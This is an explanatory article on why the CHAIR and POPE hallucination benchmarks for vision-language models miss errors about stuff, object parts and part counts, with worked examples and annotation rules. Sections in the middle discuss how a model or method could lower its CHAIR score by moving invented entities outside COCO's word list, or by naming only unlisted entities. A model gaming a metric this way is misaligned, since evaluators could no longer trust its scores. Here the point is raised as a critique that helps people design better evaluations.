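# Hallucinations about stuff, object parts and part counts that thing-only scoring misses

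## Things, stuff and parts

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs and answer questions about them, but the output is sometimes wrong about what the picture contains. A hallucination is output that describes something as being in an image when it is not. An omission is a failure to report something that is in the image.

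Suppose a photograph shows a three-legged dog on bare concrete, next to a car on blocks with its wheels off. A VLM produces this caption: "A dog stands on its four legs in the grass, next to a bicycle and a car with shiny wheels." The bicycle, the grass, the wheels and the fourth leg are hallucinated. The usual tests, CHAIR and POPE, would catch the bicycle and miss the rest. CHAIR matches the words of a caption against a record of the objects in the image, and POPE tests a model with yes-or-no questions about objects. In their standard form, both rely on COCO, an image dataset with 80 categories of countable object, which include bicycles but not grass, wheels or legs.

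Recent work still has this restriction. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used CHAIR on 5,000 COCO images for their main experiments. The six models they tested included recent ones such as Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. They studied objects in captions partly because this setting has the clearest labels to check against. That is a fair reason, and it also explains why the other three errors in the example get so little attention.

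Omissions need separate treatment from invented objects. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) traces omissions to low confidence in what the visual features show, and invented objects to wrong associations between image and text. It also reports that methods for reducing omissions often make invention worse. A model that names more of the background may therefore omit less but invent more, and a test that scores only one of these errors would miss the tradeoff.

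### From image patches to a caption

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. A typical encoder cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It then updates every vector with information from the others, so that each one also carries some of the wider scene. In most current large models, according to *LRCP* (2026), a projector then converts the results into visual tokens, which are vectors that the language model can process alongside words.

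*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, encodes images. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches in a 64 by 64 grid. The model then averages neighbouring patches to form a 16 by 16 grid of 256 visual tokens. Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide, regardless of what the image shows. A lawn may fill a hundred squares, while the wheel of a distant car shares one with the road and the bumper.

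The language model writes its answer one text token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If $F^v$ stands for the visual tokens, $F^t$ for the user's prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ for the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_L \mid F^v, F^t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid F^v, F^t, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

Each new token depends on the image, the prompt and the words already written. The dependence on earlier words is one plausible source of hallucinations. Once "car" is in the caption, "wheels" is a likely continuation whether or not the car has any.

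To mark a caption right or wrong, a researcher needs a record of what the image contains, called the ground truth, which usually comes from human annotators. The simplest kind is a list of categories for each image. A more detailed kind is a mask, the set of pixels an annotator has assigned to one object, region or part.

COCO has masks for 80 categories of objects, but none for stuff such as sky, street and grass, or for parts such as faces, hands and wheels. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, collected 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes. They started with 272 candidate categories, some of them named by children aged four to eight who were asked to list every object in sight. They voted to keep 91 and released masks for 80. They dropped hats, shoes and eyeglasses because there were too many of them, and mirrors, windows, doors and street signs because they were ambiguous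 and hard to label. Plates and desks were too easy to confuse with bowls and dining tables, and blenders and hair brushes were too rare. The team left out stuff because it mainly wanted to locate individual objects precisely, though it expected labels for both stuff and parts to be useful later.

So the list contains what a team could outline reliably and in large numbers in 2014, and nobody designed it to cover the errors a caption might contain.

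### Five criteria for things and stuff

Lin and colleagues called their categories "things", as opposed to "stuff". In *COCO-Stuff*, Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari (2016) later extended COCO with pixel labels for 91 classes of stuff and collected five criteria from earlier literature for distinguishing things from stuff. The table lists these criteria, with a car's wheel added for comparison.

| Criterion | Things | Stuff | A car's wheel |
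|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Characteristic (car, cat, phone) | Amorphous (sky, grass, water) | Characteristic |
| Size | Varies little | Varies widely | Varies little |
| Parts | Has identifiable parts | Has none: a piece of grass is still grass | Has some, such as a rim |
| Instances | Countable | Usually not countable | Countable |
| Texture | No rule | Usually highly textured | No rule |

The use of shape, size and texture to tell things from stuff goes back to Forsyth, Malik and colleagues (1996), who wanted programs to search photo collections by content. In *Finding Pictures of Objects in Large Collections of Images*, they defined a material, such as skin, as having a homogeneous or repetitive pattern of fine detail but no particular extent or shape, and an object, such as a ring, as having a specific size and shape. This difference suggested two methods of recognition: a program might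 find sky from colour alone and a telephone from its outline alone. They added that neither kind of evidence is usually enough on its own. Other materials look just like skin at ordinary resolution, but skin can be told apart because it comes in the shape of a person.

Linguists and philosophers had used the distinction since at least 1941 to explain how nouns and verbs behave, and Forsyth and colleagues did not claim to have invented it. English marks it in the grammar, where count nouns take a plural ("books") and mass nouns do not ("sand"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Mass Expressions* (2012) gives a simple test: half of a large portion of water is still water, but half of a computer monitor is not a monitor. *On the Distinction between Objects and Substances* makes the same point about vision. Someone looking at a photograph filled with grass or fur can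 name the material but cannot tell whether a discrete unit of it is there.

Caesar and colleagues cite the vision scientist Edward Adelson for countability, but he used "stuff" differently, to mean whatever an object is made of. In this sense, the dog's fur and the car's steel are both stuff. In *On seeing stuff*, Adelson (2001) observed that researchers had studied object perception thoroughly but material perception rather little. In the abstract of a talk the following year, Adelson (2002) imagined a household robot that finds something white on a countertop and must work out whether it is sugar, a crumpled napkin or cream cheese.

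The word "stuff" has since shifted from materials towards regions. In *Panoptic Segmentation*, Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018) credit Adelson with raising the importance of stuff, but they use the word for amorphous regions such as grass, sky and road. In their scheme, a pixel can belong to a thing or to stuff, but not both. This shift affects scoring because a caption that calls a steel table wooden is wrong about stuff in Adelson's sense but doesn't invent a region. A dataset that labels those pixels "table" can't be used to check the caption's claim about the material.

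The regional sense also affects the choice of tools. Dai, He and Sun (2014), in *Convolutional Feature Masking for Joint Object and Stuff Segmentation*, point out that a rectangle marks stuff poorly, because a box around grass will almost certainly include many pixels of something else. Object detectors typically report boxes, so a detector is better suited to checking the bicycle than the grass.

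The five criteria sometimes conflict. Sky is the standard example of stuff, but it is hardly "highly textured", and Forsyth and colleagues show a program that splits a photograph into a textured city and an untextured sky. Their older wording, homogeneous or repetitive, fits sky better.

Crowds are harder to classify, because one person is a thing but, as Caesar and colleagues note, a large number of people can count as a crowd and so as stuff. As a compromise, COCO's annotators marked 10 to 15 instances of a category in an image individually, then covered the rest with a single mask labelled "crowd". Caesar and colleagues also label furniture as stuff but concede that it can be either, depending on the picture. Buildings may be the most awkward case. Caesar and colleagues count "building" as stuff, which by their third criterion has no distinct parts. Yet *Semantic Understanding of Scenes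 through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) reports that buildings in ADE20K, a dataset of densely labelled scenes, have 79 different kinds of part, more than any other class.

Kirillov and colleagues call the division between stuff and things "a design choice left to the creator of the dataset". That seems right, and it means that two published rates of "stuff hallucination" are comparable only if both tests divided stuff from things in the same way.

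### Parts and their number

A wheel is a thing by the five criteria. It has a characteristic shape, varies little in size and is easy to count. It differs from other things because it depends on something else. Zhou and colleagues define an object part as a component of an existing object instance that has some functional meaning, such as a head or a leg. Parts can have their own parts. For example, a rim is part of a wheel, which is part of a car. The same word can name either an object or a part. On the ADE20K website, MIT CSAIL gives the example of a door, which is an object in a picture of a room and a part when it belongs to a car, whereas legs and hands are always parts.

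De Geus, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Part-aware Panoptic Segmentation*, build this dependence into a labelling format. Each pixel receives up to three labels $(l, p, z)$. The first, $l$, is the scene-level class, such as car. The second, $p$, is a part from the list defined for that class, so a wheel must be labelled as a car-wheel or a truck-wheel, for example. The third, $z$, is a number that distinguishes objects of the same class, such as two cars. Whoever builds the dataset decides which classes have parts. In Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, de Geus and colleagues labelled parts for two human classes and three vehicle classes. The vehicle parts are chassis, windows, wheels, lights and licence plate, and doors have no label of their own.

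A part shares its pixels with the thing it belongs to, so a dataset with one label per pixel, such as COCO-Stuff, labels a car's wheels only as "car". COCO-Stuff could add stuff such as grass to COCO without this conflict because no thing label covered those pixels.

A caption can also give the wrong number for a part that is present. The example caption is right that the dog has legs but wrong to give four, which is the canonical count, or usual number, of a dog's legs. Checking the caption against a record that lists legs only as present would not catch this error. The three-label format does not settle the count either, because $z$ numbers the cars and not their wheels, so the front and rear wheels of one car carry identical labels. A program would have to count separate patches of wheel pixels, and it would miscount wherever a lamp post in front of the car split one wheel in two.

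### How much a list of things leaves out

Caesar and colleagues measured the importance of stuff in two ways, by the area it covers and by how often people mention it.

In COCO-Stuff, stuff covers 69.1% of the labeled pixels and things cover 30.9%. Roughly 6% of all pixels have no label. Stuff also makes up 69.4% of the connected regions, so its larger share isn't due to a few huge areas of sky. The nearest figure for parts comes from ADE20K, where Zhou and colleagues report that parts cover 10% of pixels on average.

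Caesar and colleagues recognised that area is a crude measure of what a caption will discuss, because the pixels covered by stuff might be irrelevant background. They therefore examined the captions in COCO, where people had written five descriptions of each image. They used a program to extract the nouns, then sorted the 600 most frequent by hand into stuff (street, field, water, building, beach) and things (man, dog, train), dropping nouns such as "game", "view" and "day" that name no physical entity. Weighted by how often they occur, 38.2% of the remaining nouns were stuff and 61.8% were things.

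One of their examples shows how this happens. COCO's masks for a photograph of a railway station cover a train, a person, a bench and a potted plant. All five captions mention the train, but none mentions the person, bench or plant. The captions also mention the track, the station, a bridge and its brick towers, none of which is among the 80 categories.

The 38.2% figure probably understates what a COCO-based test cannot score, because the other 61.8% covers things of every sort, including some, like hats and plates, that COCO dropped from its list. The figures also contain no separate estimate for parts. Words were sorted only into things and stuff, and Caesar and colleagues do not say where a word like "wheel" or "leg" would go. The 38.2% describes how often people mention stuff and is not an error rate. Those people were looking at the picture and presumably had most of it right.

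The human captions are also short, a single sentence in the station example. VLMs often write far more. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues found enough objects to study even when they looked only at those mentioned in the fifth sentence of a model's caption or later. A person writing one sentence names the train and the track. A model writing a sixth sentence has to describe something else, and the sky, the far wall and the door handles are obvious candidates, though the noun counts from human captions cannot show how often models choose them. Chen and colleagues also confirm an earlier finding that hallucinated objects appear more often towards the end of a caption. They measured this with CHAIR, which covers only the 80 things, so the result does not show whether invented grass and invented wheels follow the same pattern.

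## What CHAIR and POPE do with words outside COCO's object list

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) dates from 2018, when captions were usually a single sentence and researchers mostly scored them by their similarity to human ones. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) showed that a caption with an invented object could score higher than one without it. One model's caption described a woman talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", although there was no bench, and scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a common similarity measure. Another model's caption left out the bench and scored 0.54.

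### How CHAIR scores a caption

The program splits the caption into words and makes each word singular. It then looks up each word in a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 categories, replaces any match with the category name, and discards the rest. "Player" and "chef" become "person", for example, and "puppy" becomes "dog". *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) explains that without the synonyms, a model's "dog" would count as a hallucination if the human captions mentioned only a puppy.

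Next, the program works out which of the 80 categories the image contains. It includes every category that has a mask in the image and every category it finds by running the same word lookup on COCO's human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the program reported too many hallucinations when it used only one of these sources. COCO's masks cover dining tables, but people also write "table" when they mean a coffee table or a side table. Human captions often leave out objects that are in plain view.

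A listed object that the model mentions but that appears in neither source counts as hallucinated. CHAIR then gives two scores, one per object and one per caption:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{|\{\text{hallucinated objects}\}|}{|\{\text{all objects mentioned}\}|}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{|\{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}\}|}{|\{\text{all captions}\}|}.$$

The "s" in $\text{CHAIR}_s$ stands for sentence, but captions now run to a paragraph. This makes it a coarse measure, because a caption with one invented object counts the same as a caption with ten, as *THRONE* (2024) points out. The released code for $\text{CHAIR}_i$ counts every mention, so naming the same real object five times lowers a model's error rate. This matters because methods that reduce hallucinations by increasing a model's attention to the image often make its captions repetitive, as *AdaIAT* (Zhong, He and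 colleagues, 2026) found.

Rohrbach and colleagues limit CHAIR to 80 object categories for "easier analysis". They do not argue that other words matter less.

### Phrases that the word lookup misreads

Looking up single words causes errors when a listed word is part of a longer name for something else. The code released by Rohrbach and colleagues has special cases for some of these phrases. It treats "train track" as one term and discards it because it is not on the list. Without this rule, "train track" would count as a mention of a train. The code also turns "toilet seat" into "toilet", because "seat" alone is listed as a synonym for "chair".

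These rules stop the program from mistaking stuff or a part for a thing, but they don't check whether the stuff or part is in the image. A model can mention a train track that isn't there without penalty. If it describes a seat on a toilet that has none, the program records a correct mention of a toilet.

Many other phrases have no special case. A bicycle seat counts as a chair, a ski slope as skis and a train station as a train. The bow of a boat counts as a tie, because the list has "bow" as a synonym for "tie". A model that correctly mentions a visible bicycle seat can therefore be scored as hallucinating a chair. The human captions go through the same lookup, which sometimes cancels such mistakes. If a person also wrote "train station", the program adds a train to the objects in that image. But then a model could invent a train at an empty platform without the error being counted.

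Two of Chen and colleagues' models seemed to hallucinate oranges frequently, but "orange" in the captions meant the colour, so the team dropped the word from all its analyses. They also note that CHAIR cannot detect a wrong number of objects. If a photograph shows one person and the caption describes two, CHAIR counts both mentions as correct.

CHAIR's grouping of synonyms can also hide errors. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that describes a child playing the drums as a man playing the guitar. CHAIR detects neither error, because it maps both "man" and "child" to "person", and "guitar" is not on its list. When the team checked CHAIR's decisions about individual objects by hand, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real and on hallucinated objects) was between 77% and 90%, depending on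 the captioning model.

### A caption with eight entities

Suppose a photograph shows a man with a bicycle on a beach under a clear sky. A model writes, "A man and his dog walk a bicycle along the beach under a blue sky, past a wall, with a basket on the handlebars." The caption names eight entities, and three of them (the dog, the wall and the basket) are not in the photograph.

The program finds man, bicycle and dog on the list. One of the three is wrong, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3. Beach, sky, wall, basket and handlebars are not on the list, so they are not counted in the numerator or the denominator. A score over all eight entities would be 3/8.

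The table shows what happens if the model drops the dog, or replaces it with an invented fence.

| Caption | $\text{CHAIR}_i$ | $\text{CHAIR}_s$ for this caption | Score over all entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/3 | 1 | 3/8 |
| Without the dog | 0/2 | 0 | 2/7 |
| With a fence instead of the dog | 0/2 | 0 | 3/8 |

Removing the dog improves the caption, but CHAIR then gives it a perfect score even though two of its seven entities are still invented. CHAIR also gives a perfect score to the version with the fence, which has as many errors as the original.

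The relation between the two kinds of score is simple. Let $m_L$ and $m_U$ be the numbers of listed and unlisted entities that a caption mentions, and $h_L$ and $h_U$ the numbers of these that are hallucinated. Then

$$\frac{h_L + h_U}{m_L + m_U} = w\,\frac{h_L}{m_L} + (1-w)\,\frac{h_U}{m_U}, \qquad w = \frac{m_L}{m_L + m_U}.$$

For the original caption, the full score is $\frac{3}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{3} + \frac{5}{8}\cdot\frac{2}{5} = \frac{3}{8}$. CHAIR supplies only $h_L/m_L$. Computing the full score also requires the error rate for unlisted entities and their share of all mentions. The full score can also be lower than $\text{CHAIR}_i$. If the wall and the basket were real, it would be 1/8, while $\text{CHAIR}_i$ would still be 1/3.

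Long captions probably contain a large share of entities outside COCO's list. In *OVFact*, Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025) marked the entities in human-written captions by hand and checked how many CHAIR's word matching could find. It found 2% in 100 captions from DOCCI, a dataset with very detailed descriptions, and 28% in 100 shorter captions from Localized Narratives. A language model found 97% in both. The 2% may exaggerate the effect of the list, because a version of the matching that also identified parts of speech found 79% in DOCCI and 58% in Localized Narratives. Wysoczańska and colleagues also point out that a model can artificially improve its CHAIR score by naming only entities outside COCO's vocabulary. In CHAIR's released code, a caption with no listed words gets a per-object score of zero and counts as free of hallucinations.

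### Could a method move errors off the list?

The fence example shows how a method for reducing hallucinations could improve its CHAIR score without making captions more accurate, even if nobody intended this. According to Ben-Kish and colleagues, many earlier methods that directly targeted hallucinations in captions worked only with a fixed set of object words, such as COCO's. Training that penalises an invented dog but not an invented fence doesn't teach the model to avoid inventing fences.

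An experiment by Rohrbach and colleagues shows a mild version of this. They prevented a captioning model from using any listed word for an object that was absent from the image. For one photograph, the model first wrote "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room", then, with "cat" blocked, "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it". Neither blanket nor pillow is on the list. Both may well have been in the picture, since the new caption scored much higher on SPICE, a measure of similarity to human captions. But CHAIR would have given the caption the same perfect score if both had been absent. The rest of the sentence changed 47.3% of the time after a blocked word, and Rohrbach and colleagues did not report how many of the new words were errors outside the list.

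There is also reason to doubt that the effect is large. Many recent methods do not use an object list while the model is writing. For example, the method in Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, adjusts a model's internal state whenever its attention to the image falls below a threshold, whatever the next word is. If this makes the model rely more on the image in general, it should invent fewer walls as well as fewer dogs.

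Even so, the list can influence such methods indirectly. Jana and colleagues chose their settings based on POPE scores, and their POPE tests used COCO objects. Zhong and colleagues set their method's thresholds by comparing a model's attention on 22,015 real and 9,473 hallucinated object mentions, which they identified using COCO's annotations.

No study appears to have directly tested whether errors move to unlisted entities. A direct test would caption the same images with and without a method and count listed and unlisted errors separately. The nearest evidence comes from work that uses both CHAIR and OpenCHAIR, a benchmark by Ben-Kish and colleagues with about 2,400 object types. They trained captioning models without a fixed object list and improved their scores on both benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues also scored the same methods on both. These results are somewhat reassuring, but OpenCHAIR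 uses its own computer-generated images, so neither comparison can show whether errors moved within the captions that CHAIR scored.

Jana and colleagues note that a model can lower $\text{CHAIR}_s$ by writing shorter captions, so they also report recall, the share of the objects in an image that the captions mention. This common safeguard does not help here, because all three versions of the beach caption mention the man and the bicycle and so have the same recall on COCO's categories.

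### POPE's yes-or-no questions

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found that CHAIR scores depend heavily on the prompt. LLaVA, an early open VLM, had a $\text{CHAIR}_i$ of 10.5% when asked for "a short caption" and 18.8% when asked for "a brief description". The paper proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces captions with questions such as "Is there a car in the image?"

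For the standard version, Li and colleagues picked 500 COCO images with more than three labelled objects each. They wrote six questions per image, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. They chose the absent objects in three ways, which give three versions of the test:

- **Random:** any absent objects from the list.
- **Popular:** the absent objects that appear most often in the dataset as a whole.
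- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the image. If a desk has a laptop and a keyboard on it but no mouse, the test might ask about a mouse.

The adversarial questions are the hardest. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the original study, correctly answered 88.7% of the random questions, 81.4% of the popular ones and 74.4% of the adversarial ones.

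Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. When they reworded the question in four ways, the standard deviation of LLaVA's F1 score was 0.78 points, compared with 3.22 points for $\text{CHAIR}_i$ across four caption prompts. This comparison is weaker than it looks. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, here the share of present objects that get a "yes". A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is

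$$\frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{2} \cdot 1}{\frac{1}{2} + 1} = \frac{2}{3},$$

or 66.7%. With the standard wording, LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time, and its four F1 scores were all between 66.7% and 68.7%. There was little room for the wording to make a difference.

A better argument for POPE is that models' answers to its questions agree with their captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions.

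CHAIR discards words outside COCO's object list, such as "wall", when a model mentions them, while standard POPE never asks about them. Half of POPE's questions need "no" as the correct answer, so whoever writes the test must know what is absent from each image. COCO's annotators looked for all 80 categories in every image, so a missing label implies that the object is not there. The labels contain some mistakes, which led to a corrected version of the test called RePOPE, but they are accurate enough to generate thousands of questions automatically. Nobody looked for walls when making these labels, so the lack of a "wall" label doesn't show that an image has no wall.

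The design also leaves out stuff in less obvious ways. The beach photograph would not qualify for the test, because it has only two listed objects. The question template, "Is there a" followed by a name, suits countable things and produces odd sentences with "grass" or "sand". But the adversarial method might work very well for stuff. Water appears with boats and sky with aeroplanes, so a boat in a dry dock would be a good test of whether a model invents water. Li and colleagues found that about half of the hallucinated objects in an image were among COCO's ten most frequent objects. If frequency has the same effect on stuff, sky and walls would be likely hallucinations, but we can't tell from their data.

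Li and colleagues tested only whether objects are present and left the number, attributes and positions of objects to future work.

### Why both tests remain standard

Researchers still use both tests. *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* (2025) lists them as two of "three standard hallucination benchmarks", along with MME, which also has questions about count, position and colour. *Focus Matters* (2026) describes a "standard protocol" for CHAIR, in which the model is asked to describe each of 500 COCO images in detail. *Look Carefully* (2026) uses the same number of images and the same prompt, and specifies the 80 categories. *VIGOR* (November 2026) reports CHAIR scores for a new kind of model, diffusion language models, which don't have to write their words from left to right.

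Many of these papers add other tests. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026), for example, supplements CHAIR and POPE with MMHal-Bench, which has various types of open-ended questions. But the main tests can still miss the errors that a method targets. In *Beyond Global Editing*, Cheraghian and colleagues (2026) built their method from pairs of true and false captions, and deliberately included false colours, shapes and counts. One of their tests was CHAIR, which cannot show whether the method reduced any of these errors.

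The main reason to keep a short list with exhaustive labels is that it gives a clear basis for calling something absent. An open-ended reference, such as a written description, always leaves something out. Ben-Kish and colleagues acknowledge that OpenCHAIR, which uses captions as references, will count an object as hallucinated if it is visible in the image but missing from the caption. They present their benchmark as a complement to CHAIR, which uses real photographs. Newer scorers such as ALOHa accept a wider range of words, but they rely on language models to extract the objects, so changing the language model could change the scores. CHAIR's word list gives the same result every time, although this means it also repeats its errors, such as those about bicycle seats.

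A fixed list also lets researchers compare new methods with old ones if both use the same prompt and caption length. Wysoczańska and colleagues criticise CHAIR's vocabulary but still report CHAIR scores to show that their approach works in the established setting.

These arguments support keeping the 80 categories as one measurement, but they don't justify treating the result as a model's overall hallucination rate. It would be more accurate to call it the "hallucination rate for COCO objects" and report separate rates for stuff and parts next to it. Those rates would need their own labels for what is present in each image, and reliable labels for what is absent.

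## When an image counts as containing sky, water or a wheel

To label stuff and parts, annotators need a presence rule for deciding whether an image contains something. They record the result as a presence label, which marks a category as present, absent or unclear. A rule seems necessary even for COCO's 80 categories. Two people who rechecked the labels behind POPE disagreed with many of them, although most people can tell whether there is a motorcycle in a photograph.

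### Disputed labels for ordinary objects

For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) re-annotated the 500 COCO images that POPE uses. Two labellers agreed on a label for each object in POPE's questions: visible, not visible or ambiguous. The table compares these labels with the original ones.

| Original label | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" (all versions) | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
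| "No" (random) | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No" (popular) | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No" (adversarial) | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, or a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The wrong "no" labels mostly involved things that are easy to overlook, such as a person behind glass or a thin stripe of carrot in a coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, and COCO's annotators had been inconsistent about whether a teddy bear is a bear and whether an airport vehicle is a car.

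Neuhaus and Hein then scored 17 open models on the old and the corrected labels, dropping the ambiguous questions from the corrected set. By average F1, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The smaller model had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions and the larger one to 44%, so the wrong "yes" labels had favoured the smaller model. The larger model missed 254 of 1,500 objects under the original labels and about 78 of 1,180 under the corrected ones.

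These changes in rank look large partly because the scores were close. On the original labels, only 1.4 points of F1 separated first place from twelfth. The separate rankings by precision and by recall stayed roughly the same.

*Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) introduced POPE-R, an earlier correction of POPE. It fixed wrong labels, such as a plate marked as a bowl, and removed cases that were too hard even for people, such as deciding whether a table with a bag on it but no food was a dining table.

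Written definitions only partly help with such cases. Hays's university lecture *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing* reproduces the annotation guidelines for PASCAL VOC 2011, an older dataset with 20 object categories. The guidelines limit "dining table" to tables for eating at and exclude coffee tables, desks, side tables and picnic benches. An annotator who follows this definition still has to guess whether the table with the bag is used for eating.

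### Why stuff is harder

A dog's ear on its own is not a dog, so the word "dog" has a rough lower limit on what counts, but mass nouns such as "water" have none. If half of a portion of water is still water, then so is half of that, and so on down to a raindrop on the lens. By that standard, a great many outdoor photographs contain water. People who ask whether there is water in a picture don't usually mean a raindrop, so the presence rule has to set a minimum.

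*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) defines sky as open sky, without branches or leaves. Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* adds that where two classes are highly mixed, the whole region gets the label of the one in front, so leaves with sky behind them are all labelled "tree". Very small patches of grass take the label of whatever surrounds them. These choices are sensible for a dataset about street scenes, but a researcher who used the labels to check captions would count a hallucination when a model correctly mentioned blue sky visible only through the leaves of street trees, or grass between paving stones.

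Clouds are hard to count because they have no sharp edges. Many slightly different collections of droplets are equally good candidates for being "the cloud", so it isn't obvious why there should be one cloud and not thousands. Philosophers call this the problem of the many. It hardly affects a presence label, because the picture contains cloud whichever collection one picks. A rule for stuff can therefore leave the exact boundary unspecified. A test of how many clouds there are is harder to justify, unless the clouds are clearly separate.

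Two names can also be correct for the same region. Caesar and colleagues found that in SIFT Flow, an earlier dataset with pixel labels, some images had the label "field" and others "grass", though either would fit a grassy field. A list of synonyms or a hierarchy of categories won't resolve this conflict, because the words aren't synonyms and neither is a kind of the other. COCO-Stuff avoids it with a fixed list of mutually exclusive classes, but a VLM can still use the other name. Dataset definitions can also be narrower than ordinary English. In Cityscapes, "wall" means a freestanding wall between outdoor areas. The brick wall of a house is labeled "building", so a model that correctly reports a brick wall would be wrong according to the labels.

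Datasets treat glass and reflections differently. VOC's annotators labelled objects behind glass and objects in mirrors, but treated reflections on glass as blocking the view. In Cityscapes, a driver behind a car window is part of the car, while Neuhaus and Hein counted people behind glass as visible. None of these rules fully settles whether a photograph of a still lake contains sky when the lake reflects a blue sky but the real sky is outside the frame. It does if the lake is treated as a mirror, but not if the reflection is treated like one on a shop window.

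Mixtures such as wet sand are hard to label because they contain water, but a caption that describes a dog on wet sand as standing in water would be misleading. VOC has a rule for mixed pixels, intended for transparency and motion blur, which assigns them to whichever object contributes most of the colour. Under this rule, wet sand would probably be labelled "sand". A more useful rule for captions might be to count water only where it forms a visible layer or pool, which would include puddles on the sand but not damp sand. VOC also treats snow or mud that clings to an object as part of the object. This works well for finding cars in winter, but the annotations don't record the snow.

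In a photograph of a packed concert hall, the crowd may hide the whole floor. An annotator who labels everything that must be in the scene would still record a floor, since the people are standing on something, but one who labels only what is visible would not.

### Parts that are visible, hidden, outside the frame or missing

The same difference between existing and being visible often arises with parts. If a picture shows a parked car with its bonnet closed, the answer to "Does the car have an engine?" is probably yes, but the answer to "Is an engine visible?" is no. The second answer relies only on the picture, while the first relies on general knowledge and could be wrong, because somebody may have removed the engine.

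POPE's wording, "Is there an engine in the image?", could refer to a visible engine or to one that is present but hidden. This ambiguity rarely matters for whole objects, because a photograph seldom gives reason to believe in an unseen dog, but it matters for parts, because a visible car is a good reason to believe in a hidden engine. It helps to record four separate states for a part.

| State | Example | Is the part visible? | Does the object have it? |
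|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | A wheel on the near side of a car | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden | The engine under a closed bonnet | No | Probably |
| Outside the frame | The rear wheels, if the photograph shows only the front half of the car | No | Probably |
| Missing | The wheels of a car on blocks, with its bare hubs in view | No | No |

If a part is not visible, an annotator can choose among the other states by looking for the place where it would be. The part is outside the frame if that place is beyond the edge of the picture, and hidden if something covers the place. The annotator can record the part as missing only if the place is in plain view and the part isn't there. Researchers try to create this state when they edit a part out of a picture.

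The four states also matter for counting. A photograph from the side may show three of a dog's legs, with the fourth hidden behind another. The visible count is three and the dog probably has four, but a three-legged dog could look the same from that angle. A caption that mentions four legs is a reasonable guess, but it would be a clear error if the picture showed that the leg was missing.

Existing annotations often don't distinguish between visible, hidden and missing parts. *How to label keypoints under occlusion* is a guide for people who mark points on animals, such as eyes and hooves. Annotators should mark a horse's back hooves at their best guess if a fence hides them, but should not mark the right eye if only the left side of the head is visible. A marked part can therefore be visible or hidden, and an unmarked part isn't necessarily missing. VOC's annotators flagged an object as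 "occluded" when something blocked more than 5% of it within its box, and as "truncated" when more than 15–20% of it lay outside the box. These flags don't identify which parts are out of sight.

VOC's guidelines also cover cases where only a small part of an object is visible. If only a tyre is in view, annotators cannot label it as a car, because it might belong to a truck, but feet or a face are enough to label a person. So an image can contain a wheel without a labelled car, and a program that looks for wheels only inside car masks would miss that wheel.

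For captions, visibility seems the better standard, because people generally read a caption as a description of what the picture shows. But it would be harsh to treat mentioning a hidden engine the same as inventing wheels on a car that has none, because the engine is probably there, while the wheels contradict the image. Counting the two separately would preserve this difference. In a yes-or-no test, the simplest fix is to ask whether the part is visible.

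### Four presence rules and their costs

A minimum area is the easiest rule to apply, because a program can count the pixels in a mask. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, a 1% minimum is 3,072 pixels. A strip of sky along the top edge would count as absent at four pixels high (2,560 pixels) and present at five (3,200). The same minimum would exclude a plainly visible wheel 40 pixels across, which covers about 0.4% of the image. The threshold therefore has to differ between categories or depend on the size of the object the part belongs to. Thin parts are a problem at almost any threshold. VOC's annotators could ignore structures about one pixel thick, including whiskers, which are often easy to see on a cat.

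If regions below the threshold count as absent, a model that correctly mentions a small strip of sky is penalised. Labelling these regions "unclear" avoids this.

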